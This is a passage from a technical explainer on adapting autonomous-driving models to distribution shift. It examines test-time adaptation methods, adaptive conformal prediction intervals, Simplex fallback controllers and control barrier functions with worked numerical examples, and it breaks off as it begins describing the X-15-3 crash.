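These were mostly ordinary recordings with no added fog or noise, so the gain does not measure recovery from a distribution shift. Sima and colleagues also selected 229 difficult scenes. The score rose from 35.7 to 60.2 in the 39 scenes with bad weather, but fell from 71.6 to 59.3 in the 11 that required yielding, for example to pedestrians. Eleven scenes are too few for a firm conclusion, but adaptation could plausibly create a hazard by making the planner more decisive when it should yield.

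Adaptation also slows planning. The base planner took 244 milliseconds per plan on a data-centre processor, and a close variant of Centaur took about 312. A car at 25 m/s travels 7.8 metres in that time. The gradient uses only past frames, so a second processor could compute it in parallel.

### Comparing past plans with the car's motion

A car can measure its own movement, which gives it some evidence about its plans. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, use this in a method called P²-TTA. Its loss has two terms:

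L = (1/N) Σ H(qᵢ) + λ‖p̂ − p‖².

The first term is the average entropy H of N perception outputs, where each qᵢ is a probability, for example that an object is a pedestrian. As with Tent, reducing this entropy raises the probability of whichever answer the model already rates most likely, even if that answer is wrong.

The second term compares the car's observed position p with p̂, the position the model plans for the present moment when it is rerun on an earlier input. If p̂ is 40 centimetres too far left and otherwise correct, this term is 0.16. The weight λ is 1, so both terms count equally in the sum.

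P²-TTA updates only the scale and shift weights of selected normalisation layers. In UniAD, a widely used end-to-end model, these number 30,208 out of 131.8 million, or about 0.02%. (Fang and colleagues give an average of 0.11% across six models, but their own counts give about 0.01%.) Each update has four steps:

1. An optimiser proposes new weights that should reduce L.
2. Projection clips each proposed weight to within 0.005 of a reference value. If the reference is 1.000 and the proposal is 1.010, the result is 1.005.
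3. The acceptance test reruns the earlier input with the clipped weights. The system keeps them only if the planned position is closer to the observed one than it was with the old weights. Otherwise it restores the old weights.
4. The reference moves a fifth of the way towards the weights the system kept.

Projection slows drift but does not limit the total, because the reference moves too. The reference can shift by at most 0.001 per update, but 1,000 updates in the same direction could move a weight by 1, which is a large change for normalisation scales because they often start near 1.

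The acceptance test uses the same observation that produced the update, so it cannot show whether the new weights will work in the next scene. It also checks only one past position of the car and does not measure collision risk.

### Results on recorded drives

Most of the experiments used recorded nuScenes drives with artificially damaged images. Path error is the distance between the planned and recorded paths, and the collision rate is the percentage of plans that would hit something. Both are averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. The recovery rate is the share of the lost performance that adaptation restores.

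For UniAD, the collision rate was 0.29% on clean images and 0.95% under severe noise. Adaptation reduced the rate under noise to 0.72%, so the recovery rate was (0.95 − 0.72)/(0.95 − 0.29), or 34.8%. The adapted model's collision rate was still about two and a half times the rate on clean images.

| Model | Collision rate: clean, noisy, adapted | Recovery | Path error in metres: clean, noisy, adapted | Recovery |
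|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61%, 5.13%, 4.03% | 31.3% | 3.28, 5.29, 4.60 | 34.3% |
| UniAD | 0.29%, 0.95%, 0.72% | 34.8% | 0.94, 1.38, 1.25 | 29.5% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07%, 0.31%, 0.28% | 12.5% | 0.58, 0.80, 0.76 | 18.2% |
| SparseDrive | 0.30%, 1.30%, 0.85% | 45.5% | 1.13, 1.50, 1.40 | 26.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08%, 0.29%, 0.23% | 28.6% | 0.57, 0.77, 0.74 | 15.0% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18%, 0.25%, 0.23% | 27.3% | 0.63, 0.65, 0.63 | 94.8% |

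The average recovery was 36.4% for path error and 30.0% for collisions. CoIRL-AD inflates the path-error average, because noise had increased its error by only 2 centimetres and adaptation recovered nearly all of that. The average path-error recovery for the other five models was 24.7%.

Artificial fog did less damage than noise to most of the models. UniAD's path error rose by only 9 centimetres, and adaptation removed 3 of those. Its collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.32% in fog and fell to 0.31% after adaptation. ST-P3's collision rate rose much more, from 1.61% to 5.38%, and adaptation reduced it to 3.15%. Average recovery in fog was 57.6% for path error but only 23.3% for collisions.

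Fang and colleagues tested adaptation on a real shift by training SparseDrive on Boston drives alone and running it in three districts of Singapore. Adaptation reduced path error and collisions in all three. In One-North, the collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25%, still above the 0.01% measured in Boston.

The benefit takes time to appear. Fang and colleagues report recovery over the course of a scene for three models, and in all three it was zero in the first five frames. For UniAD it was 16.6% in the next five and 27.0% in frames 31 to 35. If these are the frames that nuScenes annotates, at two per second, a car entering fog at 25 m/s would get no help from adaptation for the first 2.5 seconds, or about 62 metres.

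The weights were reset after each scene, and progress is reported only up to frame 35. These runs are too short to rule out the collapse described in the previous section. The method underlying RDumb improved for about 200 updates before getting worse.

P²-TTA also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. When Fang and colleagues added blur and errors of about 1 metre in position and 2 degrees in heading, UniAD still recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy. With errors of 2 metres and 5 degrees, recovery fell to 3.9%, and with 4 metres and 10 degrees it was slightly negative.

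Updates took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame, and 47.2 milliseconds for UniAD, again on a data-centre processor. At ten frames a second, a car has 100 milliseconds to process each frame, so UniAD's updates alone would use almost half of that time.

### When adaptation increased collisions

Fang and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out what each contributes. The table shows recovery rates for UniAD under severe noise. "Safeguards" means the moving reference, the projection and the acceptance test together.

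| Version | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only, no safeguards | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Motion only, no safeguards | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Both terms, no safeguards | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Entropy only, all safeguards | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Motion only, all safeguards | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both terms, no moving reference | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Both terms, no projection | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| Both terms, no acceptance test | 21.5% | −1.5% |
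| Full method | 29.5% | 34.8% |

Two versions had higher collision rates than the 0.95% measured without adaptation. The version without the acceptance test had a rate of 0.96%. The version with only the motion term had a rate of 0.99%, even though it used the acceptance test and its paths became more accurate. Every update in that run had reduced the mismatch with past motion, so passing the test does not make an update safe.

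A plan with a smaller path error can be less safe, because the direction of the error also matters. A plan that is 30 centimetres off towards a parked lorry is more dangerous than one that is 50 centimetres off towards an empty lane.

These differences are small, however. The standard nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 annotated frames. If Fang and colleagues used all of them, 0.01 percentage points is less than one plan, the increase to 0.99% is two or three plans, and the main improvement from 0.95% to 0.72% is about 14. The results are averages over three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. Removing all three safeguards also did less harm to collision recovery than removing any one of them, which suggests either that the safeguards interact in complicated ways or that chance had a large effect on the results.

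The choice of loss seems to matter more for collisions than the safeguards do. When the researchers gave EATA the same two-term loss and removed its weight penalty, it recovered 32.8%, close to the full P²-TTA method's 34.8%. The best existing method with its original entropy loss recovered 16.7%. P²-TTA had a clearer advantage on path error, recovering 29.5% against 15.8% for SAR, the best alternative.

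### When the model controls the car

In a recorded drive, the observed motion shows what a competent human driver did, so it works much like a label that arrives one frame late. When the model drives, this information is lost because the car follows the model's own plan. If the model plans a path 40 centimetres too far left and the car follows it, the plan and the motion agree, and the motion term is close to zero. The term then mostly measures the difference between the planned path and what the car's controls achieved. Results from recorded drives may therefore overstate how much P²-TTA would help when the model controls the car.

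Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of five driving models on ten simulated routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, with severe image noise. The overall driving score improved for all five. The share of routes with a collision fell from 70% to 40% for one model, from 40% to 30% for another and from 70% to 60% for a third. It stayed at 70% and 80% for the other two.

With ten routes, one collision changes the rate by ten percentage points, so even a drop from 70% to 40% could be chance. When the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, which biases the results upwards. The tests show that adaptation can help while the model drives, but they do not reliably measure how much.

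On NAVSIM, where the model was updated once before each plan, seven planners recovered an average of 9.3% of their losses. One planner recovered 30% of a one-point loss, and the other six averaged 5.9%.

### Learning after a steering fault

Some changes do not appear in the camera image. If a bent component makes the wheels point a few degrees to one side, the road looks the same but the car needs a different steering command. Reducing entropy cannot correct this, so the system needs feedback on how well the car is driving.

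Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, supply that feedback as a numerical reward. They first train a network with memory to copy human driving. During use, a second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward. After each action, the system computes

δ = r + γv′ − v,

where r is the reward just received, v and v′ are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is 0.99. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic had estimated. The system then changes the weights by ηδe, where η is the step size and e is a fading record of how each weight influenced recent actions. This makes recent actions more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The calculation runs forward in time, so the system can update at every step without storing and replaying past frames.

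The researchers tested three kinds of memory network in a simulated racing game and then shifted the steering by 0.2 radians (11 degrees). Higher rewards are better.

| Network | Before the shift | After the shift | After further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LrcSSM | −363 | −391 | −88 |
| LRU | 181 | −290 | −116 |
| CT-RNN | −230 | −423 | 143 |

The LRU, the simplest of the three because its memory is purely linear, regained only 37% of the reward it had lost. The other two finished above their starting points, but both had driven badly before the shift, so much of their gain came from learning the basic task. Results also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of several hundred points for most entries.

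The researchers then used a real one-tenth-scale car that had to follow a line on the floor. They dropped the LRU because, after initial training, it could not finish a lap without repeated human help. They ran three tests of the CT-RNN with a steering shift of 0.1 radians, and in one of them sunlight also disturbed the sensor.

| Shift | Last lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
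| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

According to the table, the best laps regained 47%, 27% and 12% of the lost reward, and the rewards for all three remained far below zero. This contradicts Lemmel and colleagues' statement that rewards returned to levels comparable to the initial ones. The paper gives no such figures for the LrcSSM on the real car, although that network learned fastest in the tests without a shift.

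This method would be hard to use on a public road. The reward came from a map of the room and the car's measured distance from the line. A road car could measure its distance from the lane centre in a similar way, but it would also need a reward for avoiding collisions, and it could not learn to avoid them by crashing. Most models also got worse before they improved, which Lemmel and colleagues attribute to the untrained critic. A person watched the small car throughout and steered it back whenever it strayed.

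### Retrieving earlier failures

Engineers can also prepare correct answers in advance. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory of scenes in which its driving model planned badly. For each scene, it stores the path a human took and scores for the alternatives. When the car meets a similar scene, the system retrieves these cases and uses them to correct the plan.

The system still changes weights to make the correction. It takes gradient steps on the retrieved cases, but these update only a small set of extra weights, which it resets for every scene. The original weights stay fixed, so errors cannot build up from one scene to the next. The retrieved cases also provide a much better training signal than entropy, because their stored answers are correct for the scenes they came from.

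Retrieval has to find scenes that resemble the current one in ways that matter for driving. Xing and colleagues search separately for similar road layouts and similar arrangements of road users. On NAVSIM, this raised the score from 91.0 without memory to 92.3. Searching with the features the model uses for language gave 90.7, slightly worse than using no memory. Ordinary retraining on the same failures gave 91.2, so most of the gain came from choosing relevant cases for each scene. Expanding the memory to 10,000 cases with synthetic scenes raised the score to 94.1 without retraining the base model.

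The system adapts only if the current scene's similarity to a stored case exceeds a threshold. In tests that searched by road layout alone, the system scored 91.7 with a threshold of 0.90. At 0.70 the score fell to 90.4, because the system learned from scenes that were not similar enough. At 0.99 it fell to 89.4, which Xing and colleagues attribute to how few scenes still triggered adaptation. That explanation is incomplete, since a system that hardly ever adapts should score close to the base model's 91.0.

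With 4,000 stored cases, retrieval took 15 milliseconds, a forward pass took 31 and the gradient calculation took 26. The total of about 72 milliseconds would fit between two frames at ten frames a second, but only on a data-centre processor and with a single gradient step.

Engineers can inspect the memory before deployment and add cases when they find new failures. But the NAVSIM scenes had no added fog, so it is unclear how well retrieval works in bad weather. The network that searches the memory uses the same camera image as the driving model, so fog could make it retrieve the wrong cases. If the network finds no similar case, the car follows the base model's plan.

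## Prediction intervals that adjust to errors

A system can also leave its predictions unchanged and adjust the margin of error around them. If a planner predicts that a cyclist will be at a certain point one second from now, it can keep the car out of a circle around that point, and enlarge the circle when recent predictions have been poor. Coverage is the fraction of true outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. Some methods can hold long-run coverage at a chosen level without any assumption about the data. These methods use labels, so the earlier impossibility results do not apply to them. In the cyclist example, the label is the cyclist's actual position, which the car can measure soon after making the prediction.

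### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a range for its next prediction. Suppose engineers take 99 predictions of cyclists' positions, made on data they did not use for training, and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction. The cyclist has a 90% probability of being inside that circle.

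This holds if the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely. The new error then has a 90% chance of ranking among the 90 smallest. This is true however accurate the model is, but a less accurate model gets a larger circle.

A distribution shift breaks this assumption. If fog doubles every prediction error, the circle contains a cyclist only if the error would have been at most 0.6 metres in clear weather.

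### Adjusting the interval after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed level with one that changes after every outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), uses the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, say 0.1, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The working level αₜ sets the interval's width, which is just large enough to contain a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. The step size γ controls how much each outcome changes αₜ. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, which kept αₜ fairly stable while letting it follow a shift.

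With these values, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If αₜ starts at 0.1, it takes 23 misses in a row to push it below zero, and the interval then becomes unlimited. If the car observes each outcome one frame later, those misses take 2.3 seconds, in which the car travels 58 metres at 25 m/s.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If M is the number of misses in T steps, then

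αₜ after T steps = α₁ + γ(Tα − M),

so M differs from its target Tα by exactly the total change in αₜ, divided by γ. That change is limited. Once αₜ is below 0, the interval contains everything, so the next outcome must be a hit and αₜ rises. Once it is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and αₜ falls. No single step is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Dividing by T gives

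|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

The proof needs no assumption about the data because the method can make the interval include or exclude the outcome, whatever it is. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T.

| Steps | Time at 10 frames a second | Bound on the difference from 10% | Possible number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.18 | 0 to 121 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.018 | 819 to 1,021 |
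| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.0018 | 9,819 to 10,021 |

A bound of 0.18 is loose for a target miss rate of 0.1, but most of the slack allows for fewer misses than the target, which is harmless. The number of misses can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ = 21, however long the run.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock-market volatility and on a replay of the 2020 US election count, with counties reporting from east to west. In the election test, intervals with a fixed level fell well short of 90% coverage when the count moved to a new time zone. ACI's coverage stayed close to 90%, with deviations about as large as chance would produce.

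### What the long-run rate leaves open

Like any long-run guarantee, ACI's allows misses to cluster in fog. Suppose 5% of frames are foggy, and the intervals miss 57.5% of outcomes in fog and 7.5% in clear weather. The overall miss rate is then exactly 10%. If the fog comes in patches of 20 frames, ACI has little time to correct its level before each patch ends.

A period of good conditions can lengthen the next run of misses. When errors are small, ACI raises αₜ, which narrows the intervals, until misses return to 10%. If αₜ has risen to 0.5 on an empty motorway, 112 misses in a row can occur before the interval becomes unlimited, and in that time the car travels 280 metres over 11 seconds. Engineers can prevent this by capping αₜ at 0.1. The cap preserves the limit on too many misses but removes the guarantee against too few, which is unnecessary for driving.

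The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the intervals are useful. In the worst case, every finite interval misses. ACI then settles into a cycle of one miss followed by nine infinitely wide intervals. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the intervals give no information about where the cyclist will be.

No method can avoid this weakness on arbitrary data. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that a guarantee for each prediction would require an interval that contains essentially every possible outcome, so researchers turn to averages over time. Gibbs and Candès prove a result about individual steps, but only for a fixed model in an environment that switches at random between states. Even under ideal conditions with no shift, their bound with γ = 0.005 allows the miss probability to differ from the 10% target by typically 5 percentage points.

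### Outcomes that arrive late

A planner uses predictions of where other cars will be in three seconds, but it can check each prediction only three seconds later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses ACI with a delay of τ steps, so that the outcome at step t updates the level used for step t + τ. At 10 frames a second, a three-second delay splits the process into 30 interleaved copies of ACI, each updating once every three seconds.

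Each copy has its own allowance of excess misses, so the total rises from 21 to 630. After 100,000 frames, the bound on the difference between the miss rate and 10% is 0.054 instead of 0.0018, and reaching 0.0018 takes 83 hours of driving. If every prediction misses, all 30 copies reach unlimited intervals after about 69 seconds, or 1.7 kilometres.

The interval can react sooner if it uses only recent errors. If it uses the last 100 errors, large errors start to affect the 90% limit once there are more than ten of them among those 100. This happens about one second after the first outcome arrives, so the circle can start to grow about four seconds, or 100 metres, after the car enters the fog.

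Late feedback helps only if conditions last long enough. El Halabi and Brandt divide the feedback delay, τ, by L, the time over which past errors remain informative. If L is two seconds, a three-second delay gives a ratio of 1.5, and most of the information is out of date when it arrives. In their simulations, this ratio explained the quality of the intervals well when each error resembled the previous one. It was less informative when only the variability of the errors persisted, or when conditions switched between distinct states.

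As with EvoPSF's updates, the feedback comes from the car's own perception, which fog may have degraded, so the coverage guarantee applies only to what the car perceives.

### Faster adjustment

With a small step size γ, the intervals adjust slowly, while a large one makes their width unstable. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run several copies of ACI with different step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128 in their experiments. Their method, DtACI, combines the copies' levels, giving more weight to copies that have performed well recently. In a simulation where the size of the shifts changed abruptly, DtACI adjusted its step size much faster than an earlier method that weighted old and recent performance similarly.

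Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the average error of αₜ over any stretch of a chosen length. The bound applies to coverage only under further assumptions about how smoothly the errors are distributed. It is also very loose over short periods. For 500 steps, the length they use to tune DtACI, its constants are so large that it allows any value of αₜ, even when conditions do not change. With fixed settings, DtACI can also miss its long-run target slightly, although they found the difference too small to matter in practice.

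Old errors can also slow adjustment. Just after a shift, an outdated model makes large errors, which can keep the intervals wide even after the model has caught up. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) addresses this by recalculating all the stored errors whenever a new outcome arrives. For each past case, the method uses the prediction the current model would have made if it had not learned from that case.

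They tested this on 1,000 simulated steps in which the relation between input and answer changed after step 250. The adjusted and unadjusted intervals used the same model and had a target of 90% coverage.

| Simulation | Coverage and width with ordinary ACI | Coverage and width with adjustment | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relation | 95.5%, 4.13 | 90.5%, 2.89 | 30% |
| Non-linear relation | 93.7%, 2.63 | 90.3%, 2.13 | 19% |

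Part of the reduction comes from removing excess coverage. On real data for crime, electricity prices and share prices, coverage also stayed nearly constant through shifts that sharply reduced the other methods' coverage.

The adjustment is practical only for models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, because for these models a simple formula replaces repeated retraining. Most driving networks don't work this way. The method keeps ACI's long-run guarantee but adds no guarantee for individual steps.

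### Coverage at each step

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, study a stricter measure. They add up the absolute differences, at each step, between the target and the actual probability of a hit given the past data, so overcoverage at one time cannot cancel undercoverage at another. They illustrate the need for this measure with a method whose intervals are all either empty or unlimited. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but its probability of a hit at each step is at least 10 percentage points from the target.

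Their own method, DriftOCP, works in rounds, each three times as long as the last. At the end of each round, it recalculates the interval's threshold from that round's errors. If the number of misses over some recent stretch of a round differs too much from the expected number, it ends the round early and starts again with a short one, so that the threshold soon reflects the new conditions. With N abrupt changes in T steps, the total difference grows roughly as √((N + 1)T), and no method that sets its threshold from past errors can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. For an hour of driving with nine changes, this formula suggests an average difference of 1.7 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

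The proof uses a very cautious detection threshold, so if every interval started to miss after an hour of stable driving, DriftOCP would need about 8,300 frames, or 14 minutes, to react. It would react sooner with a lower threshold, but the proof does not cover that case. The theorem also requires independent data, and consecutive camera frames are not independent.

A tight long-run guarantee can also make coverage at individual steps worse. If outcomes are independent and every interval has exactly a 10% chance of missing, 10,000 steps produce 1,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 30. ACI allows at most 1,021, so it must sometimes widen intervals that were already correct. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable if the permitted deviation from the long-run target shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the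 number of steps. With a looser limit, a method can keep the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data and still meet the limit on arbitrary data. The paper's method does this by using ordinary conformal intervals and overriding them only when the next outcome could break the limit. How to meet such a limit and keep coverage accurate at each step while conditions drift remains an open problem in the paper.

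### Keeping clear of other road users

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) put these intervals into a planner. At every step, the planner predicts where each moving obstacle will be over the next H steps and assigns a radius C to each look-ahead time. Its own path must then satisfy

distance to the predicted position ≥ required clearance + C.

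If the required clearance is 0.5 metres and C is 1.2 metres, the path must stay at least 1.7 metres from the predicted position. The planner carries out only the first step of its plan, then measures the obstacles again and replans.

To set the radius C for predictions three seconds ahead, the method compares the prediction it made three seconds ago with the present position. It then applies the updated radius to its current prediction. This works if errors now and three seconds later are similar, which Dixit and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true.

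Their safety theorem gives a lower bound on the average probability of keeping the required clearance. With a permitted miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, the bound is 87.9% over 1,000 steps. The proof uses only the radius for the next step, a tenth of a second ahead at 10 frames a second. It also assumes that the planner can find an acceptable path at every step. Much of the car's safety depends on this assumption, since a car at 25 m/s cannot stop within a tenth of a second.

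Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone avoiding a frisbee, running 1,000 simulations for each permitted failure rate. They compared it with two other planners, one that estimates uncertainty by resampling past data and one that uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects.

| | Conformal | Resampling | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path available, 2.5% failures permitted | 83.8% | 87.4% | 97.1% |
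| Frisbee avoided when a path was available | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance | 2.91 | 14.2 | 5.27 |
| Path available, 5% failures permitted | 80.9% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Frisbee avoided when a path was available | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance | 2.74 | 4.97 | 4.25 |

The conformal planner took less cautious paths, but it failed to find an acceptable one in almost a fifth of simulations. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in the radius when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller. Counting only the simulations in which the planner found an acceptable path makes it look safer than it was, because the theorem's guarantee does not cover the rest.

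A physical limit can replace the unlimited interval. If another car can brake or accelerate at no more than 8 m/s², then after three seconds it is at most 36 metres from the position predicted by assuming constant speed. Dixit and colleagues use such a limit, but they also stop αₜ from going below zero, which can weaken the guarantee. How far αₜ falls below zero determines how many hits must follow a miss. Without negative values, misses could in the worst case occur at every other step if the method uses at least 2,000 past errors.

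*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same kind of prediction regions to block unsafe actions while a planner searches for a route.

### Covering a whole manoeuvre

A miss rate per frame doesn't show how likely a whole manoeuvre is to contain a miss. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of frames, the chance of ten seconds without one, at ten frames per second, would be 0.003%. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an established alternative that scores each trajectory by its largest error. Engineers collect these scores from recorded trajectories and use the limit that 90% of them fall within as the radius at every moment. A new trajectory then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that radius from start to finish.

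This guarantee again requires exchangeable data, so the recordings must match the conditions in which the car drives. Fog can break that match, and so can the car's own behaviour. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car accelerates. A smaller radius lets the car drive differently, which can change how pedestrians move and make the radius wrong.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by keeping the driving plan fixed for an episode while they record how pedestrians respond. Before changing the plan, they calculate how far the change could alter a pedestrian's path and enlarge the radius accordingly. This guarantees safety in each episode with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires knowing a safe starting radius and a limit on how strongly pedestrians react, and engineers would have to establish both again in fog.

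*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also alternates between collecting data and updating the prediction regions until the regions settle. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) address shifts in the environment itself. They use a network to generate synthetic data and enlarge the regions to allow for differences between that data and reality. They report safe planning under several shifts, but only in a simulator.

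### When one miss can be a crash

At 10 frames a second, a 10% miss rate means 3,600 misses an hour for each road user the car tracks. Most are harmless because the road user was never near the car's path. But a planner that tries to save time will often drive close to the edge of the circles, where a small miss is more dangerous.

Lowering the target miss rate makes ACI hard to use. A target of 0.1% still means 36 misses an hour. With γ = 0.005, a single miss from the starting level makes the interval unlimited for 80 seconds, or 2 kilometres of driving. Reducing γ to 0.0001 avoids this, but the interval then becomes unlimited only after 11 misses in a row.

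Guaranteeing that failures are rare also takes a lot of data. To limit the miss rate for whole trajectories to 0.1%, ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 999 comparable recordings. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needs about 1.5 million per episode for its guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, because it also allows for an unlucky set of recordings. For a limit of one in a million, even the ordinary method needs 999,999 recordings. Clear-weather drives count towards the total for fog only if their prediction errors are exchangeable with those in fog.

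## Limiting what an adapted model can do

Proving statistically that an adapted model rarely fails takes more recordings than most engineers can collect. They can instead use a small, fixed program to check every action the model proposes and block any that could lead to a crash. The model can then change in any way without undermining the safety argument. But that argument relies on assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and other road users, which a distribution shift can make false.

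### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture has an advanced controller, here the adapted driving model, and a baseline controller simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses which one drives. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints, and recoverable if the baseline controller can also keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 25 m/s with a wall 10 metres ahead is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

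Suppose the baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v then takes v²/10 metres, or 62.5 metres from 25 m/s, so the car is in a recoverable state if a stationary lorry is at least that far ahead. If the lorry is 66 metres ahead and the module runs ten times a second, each check has four steps:

1. The driving model proposes an action, such as accelerating at 3 m/s².
2. The module predicts the state one period later. The lorry would be 63.5 metres away and the car's speed would be 25.3 m/s.
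3. It checks whether that state is recoverable. Stopping from 25.3 m/s takes 64.0 metres, so it is not.
4. It rejects the action and the baseline controller brakes. If the model had proposed a constant speed, the car would have needed 62.5 of the remaining 63.5 metres, and the module would have accepted.

A check that needs less computation ignores the proposed action and adds a margin for the worst action possible in one period. If the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², the module would switch whenever the lorry was less than 66.5 metres away.

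The module also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as the state was recoverable, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, which can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum time under the baseline controller, called the dwell time. In patchy fog, a long dwell time also prevents the car from speeding up in every gap.

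The hardest part is finding the recoverable states. If engineers include too few, the module intervenes needlessly, and if they include too many, it intervenes too late. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the baseline controller's planned commands during operation instead of verifying the controller in advance. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such systems fall back on a stored safe plan if a check takes too long. The stored plan is safe only while the assumptions behind it still hold.

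### Correcting an action

A safety filter changes a proposed action only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a function h of the system's state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The safe set is all states with h ≥ 0. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. If every safe state has at least one available action that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the resulting theorem: any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in the safe set.

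For a car following a lorry, h could be the gap D minus the distance the car travels in two seconds:

h = D − 2v.

The gap changes at the lorry's speed u minus the car's speed v, and v changes with the car's acceleration a. The condition therefore becomes

a ≤ (u − v + γh)/2.

For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, with γ = 0.5 per second, and its driving model proposes accelerating at 1 m/s².

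| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Action after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 54 m | 4 m | −1.5 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |

When there are several controls, the filter finds the nearest allowed action by solving a small optimisation problem, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) describes.

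The brakes must be able to deliver the deceleration the filter requires. If the lorry is stationary and the gap is 50 metres, this filter requires braking at 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. For stationary obstacles, engineers can use h = D − v²/(2b), where b is the braking the car can reliably achieve. At the edge of that safe set, the filter requires braking at exactly b.

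### When the error exceeds its bound

The filter predicts how h will change, and the prediction has some error. If engineers know that the error in dh/dt is at most δ, they can subtract δ in advance:

a ≤ (u − v + γh − δ)/2.

With δ = 1 m/s and a gap of 54 metres, the car now has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s². The guarantee holds again, but the car drives slightly more cautiously.

Suppose fog then makes the car overestimate the lorry's speed by 3 m/s. The error exceeds the bound by 2 m/s, so h can fall to −2/γ, or −4 metres, which means the gap may end up 4 metres shorter than required. This is a fairly mild failure. An error in the measured gap has a more direct effect. If the car measures 60 metres when the gap is 50, it loses 10 metres of room.

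Other errors remove the protection almost completely. If a wet road halves the available braking to 2.5 m/s², a car that starts braking 62.5 metres from a stationary lorry hits it at 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). If the camera misses the lorry, the filter has no gap to use in its calculation, so it allows every action. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe set.

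The car could estimate δ or its grip while driving. But then the safety filter would adapt too, and its guarantee would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

### The X-15-3 crash

An early adaptive aircraft controller, the MH-96, shows what can happen without an effective outer limit. NASA's three X-15 rocket planes flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968, and one of them, X-15-3, used the MH-96.

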